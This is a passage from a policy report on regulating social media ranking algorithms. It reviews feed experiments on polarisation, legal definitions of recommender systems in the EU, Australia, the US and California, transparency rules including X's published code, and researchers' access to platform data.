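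| Bridging up, toxic down | Promoted constructive posts and comments and demoted insults, outrage and fearmongering | −0.042* | −0.016 | +0.48* |
| Add news | Inserted posts from 95 reliable outlets of varied politics, up to 15% of the feed | −0.044* | −0.068* | +0.19 |
| Challenging stereotypes | Replaced the most political fifth of posts with ones that defy party stereotypes | −0.020 | −0.064* | +0.36* |
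| Bridging up only | Promoted constructive posts and comments | −0.015 | −0.025 | +0.15 |
| Diverse approval | Replaced political posts with ones that a language model expected both parties' supporters to value | −0.011 | −0.010 | −0.51* |
| All five together | | −0.027* | −0.038* | +0.32* |

The two bridging rankings differ only in how they treat hostile language. The ranking that also demotes toxic posts uses this formula:

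score = B − ½D − ½T

B is the average of six constructive qualities, such as reasoning, compassion and curiosity. D measures divisive rhetoric, such as stereotyping and moral outrage, and T measures toxicity, such as insults and threats. Suppose a calm personal story has B = 0.5, D = 0.1 and T = 0.1, and a well-argued attack on the other party has B = 0.6, D = 0.7 and T = 0.3. Ranking by B alone puts the attack first, but the full formula gives the story 0.40 and the attack 0.10, so the story goes first.

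Only the ranking with the full formula and the one that added news reduced polarisation significantly when tested individually. With five rankings tested, a strict correction would raise their p-values to about 0.07 and 0.05, so neither result is strong evidence by itself. The two bridging rankings also did not differ significantly from each other. The pooled result is stronger evidence because the researchers had committed in advance to combining all five rankings, and all five estimates are in the same direction.

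Diverse approval comes closest to bridging-based ranking, which promotes posts that people on opposing sides both value. It had the smallest effect on polarisation and was the only ranking that reduced time on X. But the test was weak, because a language model predicted what each side would value and the researchers did not systematically check its predictions.

#### How solid the result is

The pooled fall of 0.027 standard deviations is in an index that combines party ratings with how comfortable people are having friends from each party. On the 0–100 ratings alone, the gap between people's ratings of their own party and the other narrowed by 1.5 degrees, from an average of about 40. This result is significant only at the 10% level, with a margin of error from a fall of 3 degrees to no change. About half the fall in the index came from people warming to the other side, and the rest from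 people cooling towards their own.

Of 17,095 people who installed the extension, 9,386 kept it for at least a week and entered the analysis. The survey just before the election drew 5,700 responses, and the last survey, in January 2025, drew 3,739. Dropout can bias an experiment if the treatment drives particular people away, but treated and control users answered the later surveys at almost identical rates, so the comparison between groups looks fair. The results describe only the minority of people who will keep an extension that rearranges their feed. The last survey came about three to four and a half months after the new rankings began, so the study did not measure attitudes after a full six months of treatment.

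Much of the effect may come from X. When Stray and colleagues left out everyone who had used X before the rankings changed, the estimate fell to 0.015 and was no longer statistically significant. The smaller sample could explain the loss of significance, but the study does not establish that the new rankings reduce polarisation on Facebook or Reddit.

The changes slightly raised people's general trust in others, by 1.7 points out of 100, but did not significantly change support for partisan violence, empathy with the other side or well-being. News knowledge did not improve either, even among people whose feeds had extra news.

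#### Time on the platforms

Stray and colleagues report that daily use rose by about 19 seconds on X and fell by about 22 seconds on Facebook and 12 seconds on Reddit. These changes are small, but participants averaged only about three minutes a day on X in the tracked browser. The researchers conclude that a platform's existing ranking is not always the best one for its business.

The time figures probably describe only the two bridging rankings, not all five. The pooled estimates for all five rankings are almost identical to those for the two bridging rankings on every platform, whereas the five separate estimates for X average only 0.13 minutes. This is probably because the bridging rankings started a month before the other three. The pooled calculation compares people on the same date who are equally far into their treatment period, and the control group's period began with the bridging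 rankings, so the three later rankings may have had no matching controls. The separate estimates still show that most of the rankings did not reduce time on X, but a company that adopted a different ranking could not count on a gain of 0.32 minutes.

### Are the effects too small to justify a mandate?

Stray and colleagues expect a larger effect if a platform changed its ranking for everyone. They give three reasons:

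- Their extension could not reach phones, where most people use social media.
- People who become less hostile share less hostile content, which would also change what their friends see.
- Politicians, journalists and other creators would adapt to a ranking that rewarded constructive posts.

Participants had to do at least 30% of their social media use on a desktop computer. If the effect grew in proportion to the share of use that the new ranking covered, extending the ranking to phones could multiply the effect by at most about 3.3, raising it from 1.5 degrees to about 5. Any larger gain would have to come from friends and creators.

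The Niskanen Center's *Are claims that social media polarizes us overblown?* concludes from the Facebook trials that the algorithm may not be to blame for polarisation. Nyhan and colleagues suggest that what people see on social media may reflect their identity more than it shapes their views. The results of these trials and the later experiments differ less than their headlines do. The Facebook researchers treated estimates within 0.03 standard deviations of zero as null results, while Stray and colleagues present an effect of 0.027 as evidence that better algorithms are possible.

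Stray and colleagues compare their 1.5-degree reduction with the average rise in American affective polarisation, about 0.6 degrees a year. By that measure, the new rankings reversed two and a half years of increase. Over four decades, the same rate gives a rise of 24 degrees, sixteen times the measured effect, and Facebook did not exist for roughly the first half of that period. A one-time fall of 1.5 degrees also doesn't mean that polarisation would rise more slowly afterwards.

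The argument about friends and creators is plausible but unquantified, and creators who learn what a bridging classifier rewards might adapt by presenting partisan attacks as personal stories. Users also reported slightly worse experiences with the new rankings overall, mainly because of the ones that added news or challenged stereotypes. The evidence is a good reason for platforms to run larger trials but a weak basis for requiring a particular ranking by law, especially since demoting hostile posts required judging political speech by its content.

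### Simulating a change for everyone

One way to estimate effects on a whole network is to simulate it. *Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* models how Italian Twitter users retweeted politicians and news outlets between 2018 and 2022. For each user and each account, the model calculates:

expected retweets = posts the user sees × share of them from that account × chance of retweeting one

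If a person sees 200 posts a month, 5% of them from one newspaper, and retweets a tenth of those, the model predicts one retweet of the newspaper that month. The researchers estimated these quantities from the previous month's retweets. To simulate a chronological feed, they assumed that each user saw only accounts the user had retweeted the month before, in proportion to how often those accounts posted. They kept the user's chance of retweeting a given account's posts the same.

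A chronological feed for everyone split the debate less sharply into camps and also led users to spread their retweets more evenly. The gain in evenness was equivalent to about one extra account per user, out of roughly 80. The feed slightly reduced engagement, so the researchers looked for a ranking that would avoid this loss. When they halved the influence of similar users' tastes and of how often accounts post, retweets rose by 3.8 per user, but variety increased and separation into camps decreased only about a tenth as much as with the chronological feed.

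The simulation doesn't settle the dispute over small effects because it leaves out the mechanisms that Stray and colleagues rely on. It keeps what politicians and news outlets post fixed, and changes in one user's behaviour do not affect other users or carry over to later months. It also assumes that people on a chronological feed see as many posts as before, whereas those in the Facebook and Instagram trial spent much less time on the platforms.

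Its most useful result for regulators is that the separation into camps still fell in 86% of the simulated runs when only 10% of users had the chronological feed. However, the researchers picked those users at random from a highly active core, and people who would choose such a feed for themselves may differ from them.

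## Deciding which services and which kinds of ranking a rule covers

A rule on ranking must define the services and kinds of ranking it covers. Almost every website puts things in some order, so a broad definition reaches online shops and email inboxes, while a narrow one lets a network escape the rule by changing a software detail. Four sets of laws and bills show how much the wording can differ: the European Union's Digital Services Act of 2022, Australia's digital duty of care, the Filter Bubble Transparency Act bills in the US Congress, and California's limits on "addictive feeds" for minors. California's law protects children, but a rule for adults would need the same kinds of definitions.

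### Four definitions

The Digital Services Act defines a recommender system as "a fully or partially automated system used by an ..." to suggest information to users or prioritise it. The definition expressly includes search results and systems "otherwise determining the relative order or prominence of information displayed". It therefore covers even a chronological feed, which orders posts from newest to oldest.

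The Act makes this breadth workable by giving different services different duties. Any online platform that uses a recommender system must describe how the system works, except firms with fewer than 50 staff and no more than €10 million in annual turnover or assets. Only very large online platforms and search engines, meaning those with at least 45 million monthly users in the Union, must also offer a version without profiling. The Act defines profiling as EU data protection law does, as the automated use of personal data to evaluate someone, for example by predicting their interests or behaviour. A chronological feed of followed accounts is therefore a recommender system that does not use profiling.

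Australia's Parliament passed its law on 25 November 2026, according to GeekRadar's *Australia’s online safety vote puts the default social feed in users’ hands* (2026). The September exposure draft, the Australian Government's *Online Safety Amendment (Digital Duty of Care) Bill 2026* (2026), gives a service a "recommender feature" if it can "select material by reference to any information" that it "has associated with an end-user's account", and then display that material to the user. Three parts of this wording matter:

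- "Any information" includes the list of accounts a user follows, so a plain chronological feed has a recommender feature.
- "Can" refers to what the service is able to do, so a service that leaves its ranking software switched off may still qualify.
- "Account" leaves out visitors who have not logged in, even if the service recognises their device and ranks posts by what they watched last week.

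The draft definition seems broader than ministers intended. When the government updated its rules on under-16s earlier in 2026, its announcement, *Social media minimum age update targets harmful tools*, described recommender systems as "designed to be addictive" and highly personalised, but the draft definition does not require either feature.

For the choice of feed, however, the definition matters less than the Minister's powers. The draft allowed the Minister to require "specified online services" to provide "specified user empowerment tools", and to choose both "by reference to any matter". The Minister could also declare whether a service is a social media service, and exempt services that pose little risk or have few Australian users. *Digital Duty of Care* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Mallesons, notes that Parliament could disallow these decisions but that companies could challenge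 them in court only for legal error. Mallesons also counts the Minister's duty to seek advice from the online safety regulator, the eSafety Commissioner, as a check. But the draft's list of decisions that need this advice omits the powers to require feed tools and to declare what is a social media service.

Letting a minister decide which networks a rule covers allows a government to respond quickly when a new kind of app appears. But nobody can tell from the statute which networks must offer a choice of feed, and the minister could include a network that criticizes the government while leaving out a friendly one.

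The American bills define the ranking they cover much more precisely. Senators introduced the first in October 2019 (LegiScan, *Filter Bubble Transparency Act*, 2019). *Filter Bubble Transparency Act Proposed in House* (Hendrix, 2021) describes the House version as nearly identical to the one the Senate reintroduced in June 2021. The scheme was later included in a 2024 version of the Kids Online Safety Act, which AGORA lists as defunct (*Kids Online Safety Act, Title II (Filter Bubble Transparency)*, 2024).

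The House version of the US *Filter Bubble Transparency Act* (2021) applies to any "opaque algorithm", meaning a system that orders information "based, in whole or part, on user-specific data" that the user did not expressly provide for that purpose. User-specific data is any information about a person or device "that would not necessarily be true of every individual or device", so it includes data about logged-out visitors, whom the Australian draft omits. Search terms, filters, saved preferences, current location and followed accounts count as expressly provided, but browsing history, past locations and "inferences about the user" do not.

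If a user follows three football clubs, a platform can show them those clubs' posts without using an opaque algorithm. If it infers that the user likes football and adds posts from a fourth club, it is using one. This distinction fits the concern about polarisation fairly well, because a network that guesses a user's politics and ranks posts accordingly is also making an inference.

California's 2024 law, SB 976, broadly defines an addictive feed as one in which several pieces of users' media are "recommended, selected, or prioritized for display" because of information "associated with the user or the user's device". The exceptions include search terms that the service does not keep, private messages, and media from an author or poster whom the user expressly asked to see. The last exception does not apply if the service also uses other data about the user, or if audio or video plays automatically.

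Meta told a court that California's limits on recommendations to minors would make Facebook and Instagram "unrecognizable", according to MediaPost's *Social Platforms Make New Push To Block Law Restricting Recommendations* (2026). In September 2026 the state went further and banned autoplay and feeds ranked on the history and profile of users under 16 (Stanciuc, *California has banned personalised feeds for under-16s*, 2026).

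### Six hard cases

The table applies the four definitions to six cases, using the 2024 wording for California and the September draft for Australia. Courts have not ruled on most of these cases, so the entries follow the plain meaning of the words. "Too broad" marks a definition that covers a feed built only from the user's explicit choices. "Too narrow" marks one that omits a ranking that can reward divisive posts.

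| Case | EU | Australia | Filter Bubble bill | California |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Followed accounts and their reposts, newest first | Recommender system without profiling | Yes (too broad) | No | Only if video plays automatically (too broad) |
| Search results that depend only on the words typed | Recommender system without profiling | No | No | No |
| Trending list, the same for everyone | Recommender system without profiling (too narrow for the choice of feed) | No (too narrow) | No (too narrow) | No (too narrow) |
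| Posts from communities the user joined, ranked by votes, as on Reddit | Recommender system without profiling | Yes, because of the joined communities | No | Probably, because of the joined communities |
| Autoplay of the next episode in a series | Probably a recommender system, without profiling | Not as a recommender feature | No | Yes (too broad) |
| Outside developer's feed on Bluesky, ranked by the user's likes | Profiling, but Bluesky is below 45 million users | Unclear | Yes | Probably |

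#### Followed accounts, search and autoplay

Reposts complicate the first case because they bring in posts by strangers. California's exception covers media from a "poster" the user asked for, which plausibly includes the person who reposted it. The Filter Bubble bill protects "the social media profiles the user follows" without mentioning reposts. A drafter should say explicitly whether reposts count, and the Facebook trial that removed reshares gives little reason to exclude them.

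Search results are harder to classify when the service uses more than the words typed. The eSafety Commissioner's *Recommender systems* (2026) treats search engines as recommenders that also use other information, such as location. Under the Filter Bubble bill, a search engine may use the user's current location but not their location history, so it could list nearby restaurants but not favour the district where the user usually eats. It also could not use earlier searches to tailor the results for a politician's name. The Australian draft would cover results that depend on a location saved in the user's account.

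Autoplay is a way of presenting videos and need not involve any ranking. All four definitions cover a video that the platform picks from someone's viewing history, whether or not it starts by itself. They differ on whether they cover the next episode of a series the user chose. California's law exempts the next item in a sequence unless it plays automatically. That condition makes sense in a law about compulsive use, but in a law about polarisation it would bring in material such as cookery series for no benefit.

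#### Trending lists and votes

The trending list shows a gap in all four definitions. The objection to engagement-based ranking is about which posts it favors, but the stricter duties apply only when a service uses data about the viewer. A network could replace each user's predicted chance of replying with the average across all users. If it kept the same weights, posts that provoke replies would still rank high. Everyone would see the same divisive posts, and the feed would qualify as a non-profiled alternative.

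A feed that demotes like-minded sources to increase diversity, as in the Facebook trial, has to predict each user's politics. That is profiling, so the feed could not serve as the non-profiled option in Europe. Bridging-based ranking can avoid this problem if it gives each post the same score for all viewers.

A drafter could close the gap by also covering systems that order posts by other users' reactions. That wording would bring in Reddit-style voting, which has little in common with predicting clicks. In the code that Reddit once published, the "hot" score for a post with more upvotes than downvotes was:

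score = log₁₀(upvotes − downvotes) + posting time in seconds / 45,000

A post therefore needed ten times the net votes to match one posted 12.5 hours later. The formula uses no information about the viewer, and anyone can check it. A definition could cover reactions that the platform records as people scroll, such as time spent or replies, and leave out votes that people cast to rank posts. Platforms would then argue that a like is a vote, so the statute would have to settle that too.

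Groups that users join raise a separate problem. California's exception refers to the author, creator or poster of media but not the group in which it appears. New York's similar 2024 law also includes media shared to a page or group the user has subscribed to. Without that wording, a feed of posts from a local gardening group could count as addictive.

#### Outside feeds on Bluesky

Bluesky is a social network that lets outside developers build feeds. When a user opens one of these feeds, Bluesky requests a list of posts from the developer's server, which can tailor the list to that user. Bluesky then fetches the posts and displays them in its own app. The Australian draft's definition of a recommender feature requires the same service to select the material and display it. Here the developer's server selects the posts and Bluesky displays them, so it is unclear whether the feed gives either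 of them a recommender feature. The Filter Bubble bill puts the duty on whoever operates a platform that "uses an opaque algorithm", which would make Bluesky responsible for software it did not write and may be unable to inspect.

### Size, feature or risk

Lawmakers can choose which services to cover based on their size, their features or the risk they pose, and most laws combine the three.

A size threshold is the easiest test to apply. Under the Digital Services Act, platforms publish their user numbers at least every six months, and the European Commission designates those that reach 45 million, about a tenth of the Union's population, as very large online platforms. A user is anyone who posts on the service or sees material there, with or without an account. The threshold spares new networks the cost of running a second feed and focuses the rules on services that could plausibly affect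 a whole society.

Size is a poor guide to whether a service ranks posts for engagement. The European Commission has designated Wikipedia and the clothing shop Zalando as very large online platforms, though neither is a social network. The threshold can also miss a network that dominates one country. A network used by all of Portugal's roughly 10.7 million residents and nobody else would have less than a quarter of the 45 million monthly EU users required.

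How a law combines its size tests matters as much as the numbers. The Filter Bubble bill exempts a commercial platform only if it passes all three of these tests:

- no more than 500 employees over the past six months;
- average annual gross receipts below $50 million over three years;
- personal data from fewer than 1 million people a year.

Bluesky had only a few dozen staff in late 2025 but about 40 million registered accounts, so it would fail the third test and the bill would cover it. The test is even harsher on Mastodon, a network of independently run servers that exchange posts. Each server stores copies of posts from accounts on other servers that its members follow, so a volunteer running a server with a few thousand members could be processing data on more than a million people. Under the European threshold, by contrast, the whole network could pass 45 million users without any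 operator becoming a very large platform, if each server counts as a separate service.

A feature test avoids some of these problems. A Mastodon server that shows posts from followed accounts newest first uses no opaque algorithm, so the Filter Bubble bill's main duties would not apply to it at any size. Under the Australian draft, the same server has a recommender feature and would need an exemption from the Minister. California's 2024 law has no size threshold either, so it applies to a start-up with a thousand users and a personalised feed just as it does to Instagram. A feature test therefore works for small networks only if it defines the feature narrowly.

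The United Kingdom combines the two tests. Its communications regulator, Ofcom, is consulting on extra duties for "Category 1" services, which are among the most widely used in the country, in *Giving users more choice, control and trust in their online experience* (2026). A service enters this category if it has a recommender system and either more than 34 million UK users, or more than 7 million UK users and a feature for forwarding or sharing posts. The lower figure is about a tenth of the UK population, as in the EU, but it applies only to services with that feature.

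The third approach, regulation by risk, bases coverage on the harm a service may cause. Squire Patton Boggs, a law firm, reports that the Australian government accepted in an earlier issues paper that measures should be proportionate to a service's risk. The draft nevertheless applied the duty of care to nearly every online service, from email to app stores, and relied on exemptions to narrow it. Mallesons expects that sparing low-risk services will depend heavily on the exemption power. Small operators would bear much of the uncertainty over exemptions, because they cannot easily lobby a minister for one.

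Risk-based rules also depend on which harms the law recognises. The Digital Services Act requires very large platforms to assess their effects on civic discourse and elections. The Australian draft's list of seriously harmful material includes child abuse, terrorist propaganda and threats of violence, but not political hostility. The University of Technology Sydney (UTS 2026) argues in a commentary that the duty to assess risks could conceivably extend to democracy and elections but is unlikely to do so in practice. Even if the law listed polarisation as a harm, a regulator would have trouble proving that a particular network polarises its users, because the measured effects are small and uncertain. A rule aimed at polarisation is therefore easier to apply if a network's size and features determine whether it must comply, with risk assessment as one of the duties on the largest networks.

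The rule should measure size as a share of the jurisdiction's population. It should cover ranking based on inferences about users or their past behaviour, but not ranking based on follows, reposts or joined groups. For feeds run by outside operators, the drafter could put the duty on whoever selects the posts and apply the size threshold to that operator's own users. The rule would then cover a curator with millions of users, even on a small network, but not a hobbyist's birdwatching feed.

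## Requiring platforms to publish how they rank

A disclosure rule can require anything from a paragraph in a platform's terms of service to the results of experiments on its users. The European Union requires plain-language explanations, China makes companies file details with a regulator, and X has voluntarily published much of its ranking code. None of these gives the public enough information to tell whether a feed promotes divisive posts. Published measurements of how a feed affects its users would make that easier to judge.

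### What each kind of disclosure reveals

| Published | What a reader could learn | What stays hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Main parameters in plain language | Which kinds of behaviour count | How much each one counts |
| Signal weights | How many likes a reply is worth | The predictions that the weights multiply |
| Source code | The order of the steps, the filters and the data used | What the trained model has learned, and whether the company really runs this code |
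| Trained model | The reactions it predicts for a given post and viewing history | Real users' histories, and so what people actually see |
| Test results on outcomes | How the ranking changes what people see or think | Which part of the system causes the change |

In the invented example of the holiday photograph and the jab at a politician, the jab ranks higher if a reply is worth more than 1.5 likes. If a platform disclosed only that likes and replies both count, readers could not tell which post ranks higher. Disclosing that replies count for more than likes would not settle it either, because the photograph still ranks higher when a reply is worth 1.2 likes (0.112 against 0.100). To work out the order, readers need the actual weights and the probabilities that the trained model predicts.

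A trained model is a file of learned numbers, separate from the code that runs it. With that file, a researcher could make up a user's history and compare the model's predictions for a hostile post and a calm one. Reconstructing real feeds would also require real users' histories, which a platform cannot publish without exposing what people read.

### What platforms publish under Article 27

Article 27 of the Digital Services Act requires online platforms to explain the "main parameters" of their recommender systems in their terms and conditions, "in plain and intelligible language". The explanation must include the most significant criteria, the reasons for their relative importance, and any options users have to change the parameters. The Act doesn't define "parameters" or "criteria", and the law firm Freshfields notes that platforms need not disclose every parameter they use.

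Very large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year. Fabbri (2026), in *User Empowerment in the Digital Services Act*, compared the first round of audit reports for Instagram, TikTok and YouTube with what their apps offered. Instagram's explanations, which Meta calls system cards, listed 442 signals and 55 user controls across ten recommender systems. TikTok disclosed 170 signals and 22 controls. YouTube reported more than 80 billion parameters, sorted into 12 groups. Fabbri found that Instagram's cards gave neither the weights of the signals nor the reasons for them, and made the same objection to TikTok's explanations. If the Act's term "relative importance" covers this information, Instagram broke the law, though the auditor had passed it.

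The auditors disagreed. EY found that Instagram and YouTube complied with every provision on recommender systems. KPMG failed TikTok on several, although the controls on the three platforms differed only slightly. KPMG reasoned that a keyword filter isn't an option to influence the main parameters, because it removes some posts from the pool without changing how the system ranks the rest. It did accept TikTok's account of the parameters' relative importance. EY's report on Instagram defined the "main parameters" and the "most significant criteria" in the same words, which makes the second term redundant. Fabbri warns that platforms may start choosing auditors with easy benchmarks, and calls for official guidelines to define the terms.

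Some disclosures had simpler faults. Instagram lets users choose how much political content they see from strangers, but the relevant system card did not mention that control. Facebook's card on notifications appeared blank until an update in March 2025. Reviglio and Fabbri note in *Navigating the Digital Services Act* that Instagram and TikTok put their explanations on separate pages linked from the terms and conditions, which may not satisfy the article's wording.

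Fabbri studied only three platforms, in their first year of audits, and a court might read "relative importance" more loosely. But Article 27 requires an explanation without specifying what a reader should be able to do with it, so a list of 442 signals can pass.

### China's register of algorithms

China requires both a public notice and a filing with the state. Its rules on algorithmic recommendation, in force since March 2022, cover services that can shape public opinion or mobilise people. Within ten working days of launch, the company must file the type of algorithm, its field of use, a self-assessment report and the text it proposes to make public. The Cyberspace Administration of China, the internet regulator, then issues a filing number, which the company must display. The regulator published its first list, of 30 algorithms, in August 2022. The public entries describe each system's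 purpose and basic workings in a few paragraphs but omit the weights, and the regulator does not publish the self-assessment.

The same rules require companies to publish the basic principles, purposes and main mechanisms of their recommendations, much as Article 27 does. They also let users select or delete the tags a company uses to describe their interests. Reviglio and Fabbri describe how this works on Douyin, the Chinese version of TikTok. "Food delicacies", for example, divides into tags for finding restaurants, traditional snacks and buying ingredients, and users can set how strongly each should count. Users can therefore see what the system has inferred about them personally, which the European notices don't show.

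China's regime, however, is a poor model for reducing political division in a democracy. The rules that require companies to file details of their algorithms also direct them to promote "mainstream values", and a regulator that holds the details of every ranking system can more easily enforce that instruction. A democratic legislature that copied the filing duty would need to limit what the regulator could do with the files.

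### X's published code, 2023 to 2026

Twitter released much of its ranking code in March 2023, five months after Elon Musk bought the company. According to Fortune (2023), Twitter said that a machine-learning model assessed the tweets, but it did not define the models. NYU's Center for Social Media and Politics found that the release contained no data and that key parameters, feature sets and model weights were missing or abstracted. The most informative item was a short file listing the points for each reaction.

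The file of ranking weights that Twitter released in 2023 was soon out of date. The NYU centre read it as making a reply worth 27 retweets, but the 2023 weights most analysts quote make it worth 13.5. An edit may explain the gap, since the Knight First Amendment Institute noted that Twitter had already changed the file once after the release. Anyone still using 13.5 in August 2026 would have put the reply weight at 2.7 times its actual value.

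Readers of the 2023 code also found labels for posts by Musk, Democrats and Republicans. Twitter said it used them only to gather statistics, and deleted them. The labels were visible because engineers had written them into the code by hand, and X's newer system contains fewer such clues. *X just open-sourced its algorithm again*, by helloai, contrasts the hundreds of hand-made features of 2023 with the single neural network at the centre of the 2026 version. If that network favoured a person or a party, the preference would be in learned numbers rather than a readable line of code. *Code of X's Algorithm Published* (2026), from the German media research institute Leibniz-HBI, quotes an expert who argues that Musk no longer needs programmers to build in a political slant, because the model has learned that anger keeps people on the platform. The published code is not enough to confirm or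 refute this claim.

PPC Land (2026) reported that X released the new system on 20 January 2026 and that Musk promised updates every four weeks, with notes on what had changed. Major releases followed on 15 May and 13 August, after gaps of about 16 and 13 weeks. X withheld the weights from the January version, according to VentureBeat (2026).

The August release answered much of the criticism. X published the weights, the filtering code and the code that trains the model. Slashdot's *X Open Sources Its Ranking and Filtering Algorithms* quotes a TechCrunch report that the codebase grew 10 to 15 times larger. Outsiders learned several things from it that no notice under Article 27 had told them, as Antipov reports:

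- X gives 20 points to the chance that a user will copy a post's link, 40 times as much as for a like.
- A boost for small accounts lifts posts with few views towards about the fifteenth place in the feed. The settings include limits of 1,000 views, 1,000 followers and 24 hours.
- One label for breaches of the rules on civic integrity can confine a post to its author's own page.
- A report or a block affects ranking only if the person met the post in the home feed, which blunts campaigns of mass reporting organised elsewhere.

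X began testing a tool that lets users download a summary of the labels that may have limited their posts' visibility over the past month.

According to the anonymous guide *What's missing*, X has still not published the live model's parameters, the advertising auction, the prompts for the AI system that judges posts or several cut-offs, which it replaced with the placeholder 9.99. X supplied synthetic data and small test configurations instead of the real ones. Outsiders can therefore run the published code but cannot reproduce anyone's feed. They also cannot confirm that X runs what it published. In July Musk promised that an independent third party would check this, but *马斯克推动X全面开源，称“完全透明才能赢得信任”* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家, noted that X had not named an auditor or explained the process.

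### Manipulation, trade secrets and unread notices

The main argument for disclosure is accountability. The public learned how heavily Facebook weighted reshares only through Frances Haugen's leak. If the company had published its weights, researchers and journalists could have challenged that choice while it was still in effect.

Opponents reply that spammers would also read the weights. Marketers certainly use what X publishes. *X Opens Algorithm* (Houghton, 2026) turns the August release into advice for musicians on video, replies and links, and *x-algo*, a project built on the May code, includes a "growth toolkit" for getting posts seen. But people also try to game rankings they cannot read. While X was still hiding its weights, VentureBeat advised companies to have their staff engage with an announcement within ten minutes, and the Fox News team that posted divisive material to collect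 comments had no published formula either. These examples show that disclosure attracts people who want to optimise their posts, but not that it increases spam.

The risk also depends on what the platform publishes. A spammer who knows that copied links earn 20 points must still get the model to predict that people will copy the link. The cut-offs that trigger a spam filter are more dangerous to reveal, because a spammer can stay just below them. A 2019 EU regulation on platforms' dealings with businesses makes a similar distinction. It requires platforms to disclose their main ranking parameters, but not their algorithms or information that would let someone harm consumers by manipulating search results.

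Trade secrecy is a weak objection to publishing weights but a stronger one to publishing models. A rival that copied X's list of points would gain little without X's users and their histories, but a trained model is built from years of that data. X's willingness to publish its code proves little about companies with more to lose, such as TikTok, whose main attraction is its recommendations.

Few people read terms and conditions. Fabbri suggests putting explanations in the app, next to the posts, which would probably help people who wonder why they are seeing something. It would not help them judge polarisation, because individual users cannot observe large-scale effects, as *Regulating high-reach AI* (Söderlund, Engström and colleagues, 2024) points out. Someone can notice that their own feed is angry, but not that millions of other feeds became angrier after a ranking change. The paper therefore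 puts more weight on transparency towards regulators and other overseers, who can look at the whole system, than on notices to users.

### Publishing measured effects

Platforms can also inform the public about the whole system by publishing test results. *Transparency Mechanisms for Social Media Recommender Algorithms* proposes that companies use their internal test methods to answer public-interest questions about harmful effects. Companies routinely run randomised trials of changes to their feeds. A company could compare its default feed with a chronological one and report, for example, that hostile political posts made up 6% of views in the first and 4% in the second.

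Independent research shows that outcome figures reveal much more than code does. Milli and colleagues measured Twitter's promotion of hostile tweets a month before the company released any code. Three years later, a reader could study every weight in X's August release and still not know whether the feed favours hostile posts, because the weights apply to reactions, not to what a post says about the other party. Outcome figures also answer much of the objection about spam and trade secrets, since a figure such as "6% against 4%" doesn't show spammers how to exploit the ranking or competitors how to copy it.

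Measuring attitudes takes surveys and many more people. A standard test needs roughly 16/d² people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting a true effect of d standard deviations. Detecting the reduction of 0.027 standard deviations that Stray and colleagues found would take about 22,000 survey respondents per group. That is several times as many as answered their last survey, but on a platform with 45 million users, the two groups together would be about 0.1% of users.

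Published results don't identify the cause of a problem, so engineers and regulators would still need the weights and the code to fix it. The company also controls the test and can change it, as Meta did in the 2020 Facebook trial when it altered the control group's feed partway through. Outsiders need a way to check the figures, and access for regulators and vetted researchers could provide it.

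### A model clause and how to evade it

A clause that combines the useful parts of these approaches might read:

> 1. The provider shall publish, in plain language, the main factors that determine the order of posts in its default feed, and their relative importance.
> 2. The provider shall publish the weight it gives to each predicted reaction, and any change to a weight within seven days.
> 3. Every six months, the provider shall publish the results of a randomised comparison between its default feed and a chronological feed, including the share of views that go to hostile political posts.
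> 4. The provider may withhold the thresholds it uses to detect spam and fake accounts.

A platform could satisfy the first paragraph with this notice: "We order posts using your activity, information about each post and your settings. Your activity usually matters most, though the importance of each factor varies from person to person." The notice could be accurate and still describe almost any ranked feed. TikTok's main parameters are similarly broad (user interactions, content information and user information), although it also lists signals under each.

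The second paragraph requires numbers, but a platform can change the numbers without changing the feed. Suppose a reply has a weight of 5 and the model predicts a 4% chance of one, which adds 0.20 to the score. If engineers double the model's output to 0.08, they can publish a weight of 2.5 and the reply still adds 0.20. They could also train one model to predict a single quantity called "value", then truthfully publish one weight, equal to 1. The drafter can close the first gap by requiring platforms to publish each reaction's average share of the final score, which rescaling does not change. To close the second, the drafter would have to require platforms to publish the formula that defines "value" during training.

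The third paragraph would reveal both tricks because it measures the resulting feed, but it leaves room for others. The provider could run the comparison in a quiet month, calm the default feed during the test, or define "hostile" so narrowly that hardly any posts qualify. The regulator should therefore pick the test dates afterwards from a continuous experiment and require a log of ranking changes during the period. An outside body should set the definition of hostility and publish it with examples. Setting that definition involves the state in classifying political speech, even if only to count it, and American courts may object to any requirement to publish the figures. A more cautious drafter could begin with measures that don't require judging what a post says, such as how many different sources people see and how often they block authors or tap "not interested".

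## Giving regulators and researchers access to test the ranking

To find out whether a ranking system favours divisive posts, an outsider needs to know which posts the system showed particular people and which ones it left out. Public notices and source code don't contain this information, because records of what people saw are private and only the platform knows what it left out. Testers can get this evidence from the platform, volunteers or artificial accounts.

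Outsiders have lost some of their older tools for studying social networks. According to Boutopoulou (2026), in *Why the UK Needs Better Social Media Data Access*, X withdrew its free data service for academics in 2023, and Meta closed CrowdTangle, a widely used transparency tool, a year later. Boutopoulou is the lead author of a British taskforce's report on access to social media data. The taskforce found that researchers in the UK still face significant barriers, according to Gardener (2026) in *Taskforce publishes final report on improving access to social media data*.

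### Data from the platform

Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets the European Commission and the national regulator where a very large platform is based demand the data they need to check that the platform complies with the Act. They can also require it to explain the design, logic, functioning and testing of its recommender systems. In January 2025 the Commission asked X under the Act for internal documents on its recommender system and ordered it to keep records of any changes until the end of that year.

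Researchers can get internal data too, but a regulator must first vet them. They must belong to a research organisation, be independent of commercial interests, disclose their funding, publish their results free of charge and show that they can protect the data. The research must concern systemic risks in the Union, which the Act defines to include negative effects on civic discourse and elections, so a study of polarisation can qualify. If the regulator approves, it sends the platform a formal request. The platform then has 15 days to ask for changes, and can do so only if it doesn't have the data or if access would seriously endanger security or confidential information such as trade secrets. It must propose an alternative, and the regulator decides. In the 2020 election studies, by contrast, Meta could turn down a study design.

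A delegated act, a detailed regulation the Commission makes under powers in the main law, put this system into operation on 29 October 2025. It lists examples of data that researchers may request, including what individual users saw and how they reacted, the data used to personalise recommendations, and the results of A/B tests (a company's own randomised comparisons). Researchers could use these data to check the outcome figures that a disclosure rule would require. The act also makes platforms publish an overview of the data they hold, so that researchers know which datasets exist.

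The national regulator has up to 80 working days, or about sixteen weeks, to decide whether to send a request, and the platform can then ask for changes. This procedure works for a study of several years of ranking but is too slow for studying an election campaign already under way.

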